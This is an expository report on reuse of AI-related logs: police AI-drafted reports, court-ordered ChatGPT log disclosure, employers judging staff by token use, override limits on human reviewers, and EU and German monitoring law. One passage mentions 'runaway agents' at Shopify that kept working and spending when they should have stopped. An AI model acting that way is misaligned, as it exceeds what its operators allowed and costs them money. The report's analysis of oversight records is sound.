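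In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524. According to EFF, which had supported the bill, the law requires police to disclose on a report that AI helped write it, and to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. Draft One could not meet the requirement to keep drafts as it then worked, so Axon had to change it or risk losing customers in California.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in March, describes a new feature that keeps original drafts. It attributes the feature to new legislation requiring agencies to retain them. The guide also describes a report that lists Draft One use across an agency. EFF had not found such a report in the earlier manuals.

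An auditor can now compare the AI's text with the final report and see what the officer changed. The comparison depends on several choices, however:

- Axon left retention off by default, so that agencies could update their policies before they began to store drafts. An agency in a state without such a law can leave it off.
- The software keeps only the text that the AI generated before the officer began editing. It does not save the edited versions in between.
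- Officers can dictate or type extra details for the AI to include. The log notes that they did so but does not keep what they said.
- One setting deletes a draft when the agency deletes the recording behind it, even if the agency must keep the report for longer. The guide warns such agencies not to use this setting.

The missing dictation matters most for finding faults. Suppose a draft says a suspect raised a fist, but nobody mentions a fist on the recording. The AI may have invented the detail, or the officer may have dictated it before the software wrote the draft. The retained draft would look the same in both cases, so an engineer could not tell whether the model had failed.

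SB 524 shows that a legal duty can restore record-keeping that fear of liability had discouraged. Its effect on officers' candour is largely unknown, because no published comparison shows whether they edit more carefully or report more AI errors when they know the first draft will be kept. Any change might appear in the short survey that asks officers why they rejected a draft, which Axon already collects.

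### ChatGPT conversations as evidence

Companies that provide AI models keep abuse-monitoring logs, which hold customers' prompts and the models' answers for a limited time so that the company can investigate misuse. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the companies' documentation as of May 2026. OpenAI kept these logs for 30 days by default for organisations that build software on its models. Google's equivalent service kept them for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. OpenAI let approved customers exclude their content from the logs or choose "zero data retention".

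A short retention period limits function creep because nobody can reuse a conversation that the provider has deleted. It also limits what a court can obtain, which led to a dispute in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, filed in December 2023. The Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their articles to build ChatGPT, and they wanted to search users' conversations for answers that reproduced those articles.

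In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered consumer ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted, and content from customers' own software. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended this duty from 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep most of what it had already saved. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), it did not have to keep saved data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI said that the Times was still demanding a specific set of data from April to September.

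The publishers wanted to read conversations as well as preserve them. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations after removing details that identified users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample left out ChatGPT's business and education versions and customers' own software. It also predates the preservation order, so OpenAI had not kept these conversations only because of that order.

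In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI objected that courts do not let people who sue Google search tens of millions of private Gmail accounts, and should not allow the equivalent for AI. It offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In December, Wang refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she saw no demonstrated risk to privacy, given the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the data. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

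Conversations are harder to anonymize than tables because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in their own words. Users could therefore still be identified, although the restrictions on access make this less likely. But if OpenAI had run the search itself, the publishers would have had to trust the company they were suing to find the evidence against it. A complete random sample also lets the publishers estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, which they could not do from matching conversations alone. For the same reason, a safety auditor would need a complete sample to estimate how often a model gives dangerous advice.

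In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Logs from before a fix show the fault most clearly, so they are useful to engineers and to opponents in court. A company that expected such an order would have an incentive to delete old logs once it had fixed a fault.

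Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November 2026 that the parties in the case were still waiting for a ruling on whether the law permits using articles for training.

### Whether anyone logged less

The orders may well have made users more guarded or led businesses to choose services that store less. The programmer Willison predicted that paying customers might move to providers whose retention policies a court had not overridden, but no published figures show that this happened. The best evidence would be the number of OpenAI customers choosing zero data retention before and after May 2025, or a comparison of how often people discussed sensitive subjects with ChatGPT and with a rival that faced no such order.

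OpenAI's default retention period gives a little evidence against a change. It was 30 days for customers' own software before the lawsuit, and Ansari found the same figure in May 2026. When the preservation duty ended, the company returned to its earlier practice of deleting data. A firm could still log less without changing its published default, for instance by recording fewer details of each conversation.

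In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of destroying evidence by deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practices, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. A heavy penalty would give other AI companies a reason to keep logs once a lawsuit is likely, much as a higher penalty for hiding increases reporting in the simple model. It would do less to stop a company from deciding, before anyone sues, not to create the logs.

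## AI logs used to judge workers and human reviewers

An employer can read its own logs without a court order or a public-records request, so appraising staff is one of the easiest ways to reuse them. This reuse affects the people whose frank entries an oversight log needs. Chappidi and colleagues, who developed the theory of accountability capture, asked 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems what records their organisations keep and how staff had reacted.

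### A survey of 100 practitioners

The researchers recruited 400 working professionals with experience in software development through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Those who said they had worked with algorithmic systems could take the full survey, until 100 had completed it. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

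| Respondents who said that | Share |
|---|---|
| their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| record-keeping had changed their organisation | 58% |
| their organisation uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| employees had tried to evade record-keeping or push back against it | 23% |
| employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22% |
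| possible reuse of the data was a concern | 18% |

Of the 58 respondents who saw a change in their organisation, 50 called it positive, mentioning better compliance, efficiency and employee wellbeing. One said that colleagues "became more serious" about documenting what was relevant. This gives some support to the claim that people keep better records under scrutiny, but many respondents run or build these systems and may judge them from the employer's side.

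Other answers support the opposing claim. One respondent had seen people make "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (their performance targets) and change it back once the audit was over. The auditors would have examined false records, and unless the system kept a history of edits, anyone who checked later would have found only accurate ones. But this is one anecdote, with no details of the organisation or the records. Another respondent blamed evasion on employees who struggled with the technology, so fear was not the only reason for it.

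The survey also suggests how often organisations keep records for both safety and appraisal. Of the 100 respondents, 74 said that their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 47 said the same about staff performance. Respondents could choose several purposes, so at least 21 must have chosen both, though they may have had different records in mind for each. Even so, only 18 were concerned about reuse. Perhaps people who run such systems find reuse normal, or few of them expect anyone to appraise them from the records.

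These percentages describe an online panel, not organisations in general, and respondents reported what they had noticed other people do. The 23% includes people who complained openly, which is a form of candour, and excludes anyone who evaded the records without a colleague noticing. The survey did not measure safety reporting, so it cannot show whether employees who disliked the records also stopped reporting problems.

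### Log-ins and tokens in appraisals

In 2025 and 2026, several large employers began judging staff by how much they used AI, measured in log-ins, queries or tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token.

The language-learning company Duolingo announced in April 2025 that AI use would count in performance reviews. A year later, according to *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026), its chief executive had dropped the metric. SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, reports that employees had criticised the policy as promoting AI for its own sake.

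In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture began collecting the weekly log-ins of some senior employees and told them that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of its AI tools. *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times (2026), adds that staff in 12 European countries and those working on US government contracts were exempt. Two people familiar with the policy called some of the tools "broken slop generators", a safety-relevant opinion that they gave to a newspaper anonymously. An employee who agrees with them but logs in every week to stay eligible for promotion would appear in Accenture's data as a satisfied user. SHRM reports that by August Accenture was asking staff not to use AI for simple tasks such as emails, because of the cost. Fortune (2026) names the accounting firm KPMG and the doorbell-camera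 maker Ring as other companies that linked AI use to pay or career prospects.

None of these reports documents gaming, and the evidence for it comes mainly from software engineers. An engineer at Salesforce told *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, that a widget on each engineer's screen compared their spending on AI with an expected minimum. In one week the minimum was $100 for one coding tool and $70 for another. Anyone could look up a colleague's spending, and many engineers did so to work out how much would put them slightly above average. Some asked the AI to build things unrelated to their jobs. An anonymous source told Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, that token counts were also linked to employees' performance profiles, but this is unconfirmed.

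An engineer at Microsoft told Gergely that they had asked an AI tool questions the documentation already answered, and had it prototype features they never meant to build. The engineer was fairly new, worried about job security and did not want to look like someone who "uses too little AI".

Amazon employees reportedly gave AI agents meaningless tasks to climb Kirorank, a leaderboard that other employees had built. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a high rank brought anything more than "brownie points", so people may manipulate a metric even when no formal penalty depends on it. Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026.

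*Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes new guidance that Amazon issued to software engineers in October. Terk Terkowitz, the senior engineer who wrote it, called token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity. He asked engineers whose work did not benefit from AI to document why and tell their managers, and promised that this would be "a finding, not a failing". Of these employers, Amazon came closest to protecting candid reports about an AI tool. But the guidance also allows managers to keep using the counts "with care and judgement", and encourages them to compare their heaviest users with their lightest. An engineer who finds that the tool doesn't help will probably be among the lightest users, and may not speak up if they fear the comparison more than they trust the promise.

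The most serious allegation comes from 26 employees who sued Meta in July 2026 over its plan to cut about 8,000 jobs. According to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, they claim that the company chose whom to lay off using token dashboards, records of keystrokes and other activity, and algorithm-assisted performance rankings. People on medical or parental leave could not accumulate such scores. Meta replied that managers, not AI, had made the decisions, using criteria such as past performance ratings and location. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge refused to halt the layoffs but found that the case raised "serious questions". If the employees are right, the counts were probably accurate, but Meta was wrong to treat low use as poor work.

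None of the published accounts describes these employers as first collecting the data for security or safety. Accenture began collecting log-ins to help decide promotions, according to The Irish Times, and Microsoft set up its token dashboard to encourage staff to experiment with AI, according to Gergely. Amazon tracked tokens to measure costs, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). Amazon's case is a fair example of function creep, because employees then turned usage into a ranking and managers are now allowed to consult token counts when they think about performance. These cases are therefore good evidence of how people behave when a log is used to judge them, but not of what happens when a safety log is given a second use.

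A usage log can also become more useful for safety than its makers intended. In 2025 the online-commerce company Shopify built a token leaderboard to celebrate heavy users, then later renamed it a usage dashboard so that people would not compete. Shopify now cuts off a user's access when their spending jumps within a day. Its head of engineering told Gergely that this had caught "runaway agents", meaning AI programs that keep working and spending when they should have stopped, and had exposed bugs in the company's own systems. He also asks the heaviest users what they are working on, which would quickly reveal most padded usage.

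### What a quota did to one company's log

Interviews show that gaming happens, but not how much of a log it can fill. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could measure this in *When Less Is More* because they had the full text of every query that employees of a large Chinese medical-device company sent to its internal AI assistant.

The company, called MedTech Corp in the paper, gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff access to the assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned those who fell short and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

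The quota brought in new users, including the 31.2% of staff who first used the assistant in April. It also led employees to pad the log. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity surged toward the end of the month. Gong and colleagues classed 31% of queries as unrelated to work or exact repeats of a query the employee had already sent that month. They used an AI model to identify work-related queries, and its classifications agreed well with human judgments on a sample of 1,000. The true share of padding was probably higher, because slightly reworded queries did not count as repeats.

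In July 2025 headquarters halved the quota to 100 because staff found 200 too burdensome. It had not examined their queries, although the text was in its log. Some branches read the memo announcing the change as an order and others as a suggestion, so 19 branches switched at once, some switched later and 15 kept the old quota until at least December. This allowed Gong and colleagues to compare branches that had switched with those that had not. In branches that switched, employees sent about 29 fewer queries a month than they otherwise would have, a fall of 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the decline, and the change in genuine work queries was too small to distinguish from chance. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

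The branches were not chosen at random, and those that acted quickly on the memo may have had better managers. But their sales had followed the same trend as the others' before the switch, which makes this explanation less likely. The study measured queries and sales, not error reports, but it shows that a usage log can mislead an employer who looks only at totals. If the assistant gives wrong answers to 5% of genuine questions, 31% of all queries are padding, and nobody notices or cares about wrong answers to the padding, the error rate in the log will appear to be about 3.5%.

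### A limit on overrides

Unlike a usage quota, which mostly adds worthless entries to a log, a limit on overrides keeps valuable ones out. Employers have understandable reasons to count overrides, since a reviewer who rejects far more outputs than colleagues may be careless, badly trained or hostile to the software. But once the count becomes a target, Campbell's law applies.

Suppose Holm reviews 1,000 outputs in a month. Fifty are wrong, and she recognises 40 of them. With no limit on overrides, she overrides those 40, and the ten she missed take effect. If her manager then limits her to 20 overrides a month, at least 20 errors she has recognised go uncorrected, even if she uses every override on a real error.

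| | No limit | At most 20 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs Holm recognises | 40 | 40 |
| Overrides | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs that take effect | 10 | 30 |
| Agreement shown in the log | 96% | 98% |

Three times as many wrong decisions now reach claimants, but the log shows Holm and the AI system agreeing more often than before. A manager reading it could easily conclude that the system had improved. An engineer who treats accepted outputs as correct would train the system's next version on 30 wrong answers marked as right, up from ten.

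The limit also discourages honest comments. Before the limit, Holm could write "Model read an old payslip again" beside an override. If she approves a refusal because she has no overrides left, the same remark would record that she knowingly let a mistake stand. She has every reason to type "Evidence reviewed" instead, so the discretionary entry becomes less truthful along with the automatic one. Afterwards nobody can tell the 20 errors she accepted deliberately from the ten she did not notice.

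Auditors might still detect the limit from its side effects. If errors arrive evenly and Holm corrects each one she sees, her overrides will stop about halfway through the month, when she runs out. If she saves them for the claims where a mistake would do most harm, they will be more evenly spread and harder to interpret. With many reviewers, an auditor could check whether unusually many finish the month on 19 or 20 overrides, as the Chinese employees finished on 200. Rechecking accepted outputs is more direct but takes work. In a random sample of 100, the auditor would expect about three errors with the limit and one without, a difference small enough to be chance.

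A minimum would also do damage, by pushing reviewers to override too often. An employer worried that reviewers were approving everything might require at least 60 overrides a month. Holm would then have to reverse at least 20 outputs that she had no reason to think wrong.

### Polish job centres and an American insurer

Real employers have discouraged overrides in less obvious ways. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions. The profile determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but had to justify the change. Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues studied the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. AlgorithmWatch, a research organisation in Berlin,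 later attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

Of those three reasons, only fear is a response to how someone might use the record. A clerk who trusts the computer has nothing to report, and one who is short of time may want to report a problem but be unable to fit in writing the justification. The override rate is equally low in all three cases, and it would also be low if the profiles were nearly always right. A clerk who disagreed with a profile might even have avoided the justification by changing one of the 24 answers before the computer calculated the result, in which case the log would contain no override.

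naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, managed the care of older patients who had left hospital for a nursing home, and used an algorithm to predict how long each would need to stay. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health-news site STAT reported that the company had told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the algorithm's predictions, and had then tightened the target to 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

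For one patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. If a case manager has ten such patients, their predicted stays add up to 200 days, and the target allows two extra days in total. If one patient needs five more days, the manager must either miss the target or cut a total of three days from the other nine patients' stays. Such a target can therefore harm patients whose predictions were correct, unlike a simple limit on overrides.

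It also makes the algorithm hard to evaluate. When employees' jobs depend on making patients' stays match the predicted lengths, the two will match fairly well even if the predictions are poor, so comparing them is a weak test of the algorithm. An evaluator would need an outcome that case managers could not influence so easily, such as whether patients soon returned to hospital. STAT's reporting is good evidence of the pressure, but it does not include a count of how often case managers followed a prediction they thought was wrong.

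### AI companies' logs of their own staff

Companies that develop AI models also log how their own employees use them. These logs matter for safety because staff often work with a new model before anyone outside the company does, so they may be the first to see it misbehave. In public, the companies describe this monitoring mainly as a way to detect misuse, leaks and dangerous behaviour by the models. Some also use the data for research. In 2025, Anthropic published a study of how AI was changing its engineers' work, based partly on records of their coding sessions. In their public statements, companies tend to give more detail about what they look for than about which managers can read a named employee's prompts or whether those prompts can count in an appraisal.

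Meta offers an example of what can happen when employees have wide access to AI logs. An employee used company data to build a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and listed the 250 who used the most tokens. Engineers told Gergely that people near the top were producing throwaway work, and that this was obvious from their prompts, which colleagues could read. One engineer also linked some outages to what looked like careless AI-generated code from someone who seemed to care more about quantity than quality. Meta took the leaderboard down soon after the press reported on it. A long-serving engineer guessed that its real purpose had been to generate examples for training Meta's next coding model. Nobody at Meta has confirmed this, but if it is true, those examples included a good deal of throwaway work.

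Reading the prompts revealed gaming that the token counts had hidden, which is a reason to let someone see them. But engineers also use prompts to admit confusion or to test whether a model will help with something dangerous. To a manager who doesn't know about the test, the log would look much like misuse.

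## What employee-monitoring law allows

In Europe, an employer that wants to read its staff's prompts or count their overrides has to consider the AI Act, data-protection law and national labour law. American employers face fewer restrictions, most of which only require them to tell staff about the monitoring.

### The AI Act's rules on logs

The AI Act divides responsibility for logs between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to *Article 12*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, providers must build automatic logging into high-risk systems, and it must work throughout a system's life. The logs must help people notice when the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, let the provider track the system after selling it, and let the deployer monitor it in use.

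Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, under the rule reproduced in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Both duties cover only automatically generated logs under the organisation's control, and apply unless data-protection law requires otherwise. The times and outputs in Holm's log clearly count as automatically generated, but her typed reason may not, so the benefits office might be free to delete her remark about the payslips sooner.

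Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and "the affected workers" before using a high-risk system at work. The employer must tell them that they will be subject to the system's use, but the article does not require it to say what the log contains or who will read it. Holm may not count as an affected worker, since the system assesses claimants rather than her. If her manager began using the log in appraisals two years later, Article 26 would not require a second notice. This would change if the manager bought an AI tool to score caseworkers from the log, because the Act classes AI systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk in their own right.

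Article 12(3) of the EU AI Act requires logs to identify the people who checked a result, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. These logs must also record when each use began and ended, the database searched and the input that produced a match. The names matter because the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some compliance guides wrongly apply the naming requirement to every high-risk system. Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)*, for example, lists it among the mandatory contents under Article 12(2).

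Article 12 therefore does not require the log to name Holm. Unless another law requires the office to record who decided each claim, the office could log a code that only a gatekeeper can link to her.

None of the three articles bars an employer from reusing a log. Article 12 sets out the purposes a log must serve but doesn't limit its other uses. The EU's 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, do limit the reuse of some other data. Their Article 4a covers sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, that organisations process to detect bias. Organisations must put technical limits on the reuse of this data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. For logs, the amendments only restate that data-protection law applies.

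The amended Article 77 also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain records and other documentation kept under the Act when they need them for their work. These bodies go through the authority that supervises the AI system, and that authority can request the material from the provider or deployer.

None of these logging and notice duties applies yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the new dates:

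| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems used in listed fields (Annex III), such as employment or public benefits | from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law (Annex I), such as medical devices | from 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities and already in use when the rules start | by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If the benefits office has its system running before December 2027 and makes no such change, it has until August 2030 to comply.

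### Testing a new purpose under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts reuse more directly. Under its purpose limitation rule, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. A new purpose can differ from the original ones and still be compatible. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility, which an organisation must consider unless the person has consented to the new use or a law permits it for certain important reasons.

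Suppose the benefits office told staff that the log exists to check the AI system's safety, and a manager now asks for each caseworker's override rate to use in appraisals. The rates are personal data because they concern identifiable people, and removing the names does not change this if the manager can still work out who the caseworkers are. Consent is unlikely to help, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer. If no national law authorises the appraisal, the office has to weigh the five factors. The table compares the manager's request with a milder one for team totals to help plan training.

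| Factor | Named override rates for appraisal | Team totals for planning training |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak, since one examines the software and the other judges the employee | Strong, since better-trained reviewers catch more errors |
| Context of collection | Staff could not refuse the log and were told it was for safety | Staff would probably expect this use |
| Nature of the data | Fairly routine, though override rates can reflect difficult claims | Numbers about groups |
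| Consequences for the person | Lower pay, lost promotion or dismissal | Perhaps a day of training |
| Safeguards | Few while the names remain | No names, and teams large enough to hide individuals |

The GDPR does not assign weights to the factors, and no leading decision has applied them to an AI oversight log. Override rates tied to named reviewers would probably fail the test, while team totals would probably pass. The manager's best argument is that the AI Act requires competent human oversight, so checking Holm's competence as a reviewer is part of safety. This argument is fairly strong if the office uses her figures to decide whether she needs training, but much weaker if it uses them to set her pay.

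Even if the new purpose passes, the office must tell staff before it starts and must use no more data than the purpose needs. If it fails, the office can still announce appraisal as an additional purpose for future entries, provided it has a legal ground for collecting them. Purpose limitation therefore mainly protects what people have already written. An employer who announces both purposes on the first day has no change to justify. Holm would then know from the start that her entries could be used to appraise her, which would give her a reason to type "Evidence reviewed" from her first entry.

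Courts can approve uses that an employer would find hard to justify alone. In a Swedish dispute over the hours worked on a building project, one company wanted the other's electronic staff register, which existed mainly for tax inspections. The EU's Court of Justice decided in *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023) that a national court may order disclosure of such a register, but must first consider the workers' interests and whether less data, or data without names, would be enough. A lawyer for one of the benefits office's claimants could therefore obtain the log after the manager's request had failed.

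The GDPR also gives claimants a right to see data about themselves. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted it, but not their names, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights and the staff's rights had been weighed too. A claimant who asked the benefits office for her data might receive Holm's remark about the payslip without Holm's name. That would help the claimant, but Holm would still have to consider that someone outside the office might read what she typed.

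### A chat transcript and a warehouse scanner

The European Court of Human Rights considered an employer's monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). At his employer's request, a sales engineer in Bucharest had set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company recorded his messages for about a week, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. The company banned personal use of its computers, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had warned him that it might read his messages.

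The judges ruled 11 to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect the engineer's private life. They said national courts should examine prior notice, the extent of the monitoring, the employer's reasons, the availability of milder methods, the consequences for the employee, and safeguards. When examining the consequences, courts should ask whether the employer used the results for its declared aim. This gives employees an argument against function creep, but it is only one of several considerations. The case was against the state, not the employer, and the engineer was awarded only some of his legal costs.

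Appraisal from automatic records was central to the French case against Amazon France Logistique, which runs the company's warehouses there. Each worker carried a scanner that recorded every item they handled. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the French data-protection authority's account of the case, explains that Amazon used the data to manage stock in real time, and also to assess employees each week, plan their work and train them. In December 2023 CNIL fined the company €32 million. It objected to three indicators in particular:

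- "Stow Machine Gun" flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

CNIL did not forbid Amazon from using scanner data to appraise workers. It thought supervisors needed only totals for each employee, compiled weekly for example, rather than every detail from the past 31 days.

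Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of European administrative rulings, reports that the court found all three indicators lawful on 23 December 2025. But the court agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR by keeping them all for 31 days for various purposes, and it reduced the fine to €15 million.

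PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons. The judges found that the 1.25-second indicator was meant to reveal handling errors, not to make people work at a particular speed. The idle indicator ignored short pauses, and the latency indicator covered only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks. Amazon lost on data storage because it could not show why it needed to keep every indicator for a month.

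By the same reasoning, the benefits office could probably flag decisions that took only a few seconds, to find caseworkers who approve outputs without reading them. It would have more trouble justifying a detailed history of every caseworker's pauses.

The AI Act will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months, about six times as long as the period in the storage ruling. The ruling was about indicators that Amazon failed to justify keeping for appraisal and similar purposes, whereas the Act requires storage so that people can examine the system. The benefits office could satisfy both rules by keeping the full log where only safety staff can read it and giving managers, at most, summaries that are soon deleted. It would break the minimisation rule if it treated the six-month duty as permission for managers to browse the log.

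### Two dismissals in Germany

The German Federal Labour Court has decided two cases on whether an employer can rely on a record it should not have made or kept. In the earlier one, a company dismissed a web developer for using his work computer for private purposes. The company had taken regular screenshots and installed a keylogger, a program that records everything a person types. It had told staff that it would log internet traffic and the use of its systems, according to *Überwachung mittels Keylogger* (2017), a report on a legal news service. TLfDI's *Keine Kündigung infolge illegaler Überwachung des PC!* (2017), a press release from the data-protection authority in Thuringia, even describes the notice as covering the keylogger.

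The court nevertheless treated the keylogger as covert monitoring. It ruled that an employer may use one only if specific facts suggest that the particular employee has committed a crime or another serious breach of duty. The company had no such suspicion, so it could not use the findings as evidence in court, as the lawyer Picot explains in *Germany*. A general announcement of logging therefore did not allow the company to record everything.

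The later case concerned a foundry worker who had signed up for an overtime shift on Saturday, 2 June 2018. His employer accused him of entering the site, leaving before the shift began and trying to collect the pay. After a tip-off, it had checked recordings from a clearly marked camera at the gate. FRA's *Germany / Federal Labour Court / 2 AZR 296/22*, a summary from the EU's fundamental-rights agency, notes that the employer had promised on signs at the gate to keep recordings for only 96 hours. It kept the footage longer than that. The company dismissed him in October 2019, and two lower courts sided with him.

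On 29 June 2023 the Federal Labour Court reversed their decisions on the dismissal and sent the case back for a new hearing. Its judgment, Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Offene Videoüberwachung* (2023), holds that courts may normally use recordings from open surveillance to prove a deliberate breach of contract, even if the employer did not fully comply with data-protection law. The judges reasoned in four steps:

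1. The GDPR lets courts process personal data for legal proceedings, even when the employer collected the data for another purpose.
2. A person can normally demand the deletion of unlawfully processed data, but not when someone needs it to pursue or defend a legal claim.
3. Courts should exclude evidence only when a worker's fundamental rights compel them to. A worker who knows about a camera and deliberately cheats in front of it rarely deserves that protection.
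4. Fines and damages remain available as penalties for the employer's own breach.

The court also thought the purpose had not changed, because the camera had always served to protect the employer's interests and, if necessary, to enforce its claims. If courts define purposes this broadly, purpose limitation offers little protection, because an employer could argue that almost any log protects its interests, including one it introduced for safety.

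The court held that an employer and its works council, the body employees elect to represent them, have no power to ban evidence and cannot effectively stop the employer from describing workplace events in an individual lawsuit. Even a written agreement that the log will never count against anyone could therefore fail to keep the log out of a dismissal case, though it could still bind managers during appraisals.

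The ruling concerns only open surveillance and deliberate breaches, and it still allows courts to exclude evidence after a serious violation of someone's rights, as in the keylogger case. An employer that introduces clearly irrelevant footage of a worker may have to pay compensation. The judges did not decide whether an employer may use a surveillance record to prove an honest mistake, which is what most near-miss reports describe.

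### Works councils, unions and notices

National rules differ on whether staff have a say before an employer starts logging and on how the employer may use the log afterwards. The table includes the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and delivery firms.

| Rule | Who may read the log | For what | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
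| Germany, works-council rights | Whoever the agreement with the works council allows | Purposes in the agreement | Court order to stop, and possibly damages or a fine |
| Italy, Article 4 of the Workers' Statute | The employer, often only after union agreement or official approval | Any purpose connected with the job, if staff have been told | Criminal penalties, and the employer generally cannot rely on the data |
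| Platform Work Directive | The platform, within the GDPR's limits | Managing work, but not analysing emotions or private conversations | Fines up to the GDPR's maximum |
| New York | The employer | Any lawful purpose | Penalties of $500 to $3,000 |
| California | The business and its contractors | Purposes it disclosed, or compatible ones | Fines, but employees can sue only over certain data breaches |

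In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology designed to monitor staff behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the rule covers a log that contains reviewers' names. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, works councils have also had a right to expert help when they have to assess an AI system. Public offices have staff councils with similar rights under separate laws.

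The works council's power depends on whether the employer can read the record. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. OpenAI might store their conversations, but the employer could not see them and so was not monitoring anyone. If the company had bought business accounts with a dashboard for managers, the council would have had a much stronger case.

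Breaking such an agreement can cost an employer little. One employer tested the personnel software Workday with real employee data and transferred more of it than its works agreement allowed. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded an employee €200 for losing control of his data. The GDPR permits fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, but some countries, including Germany, exempt public authorities, so a German benefits office that misused its log would probably not be fined.

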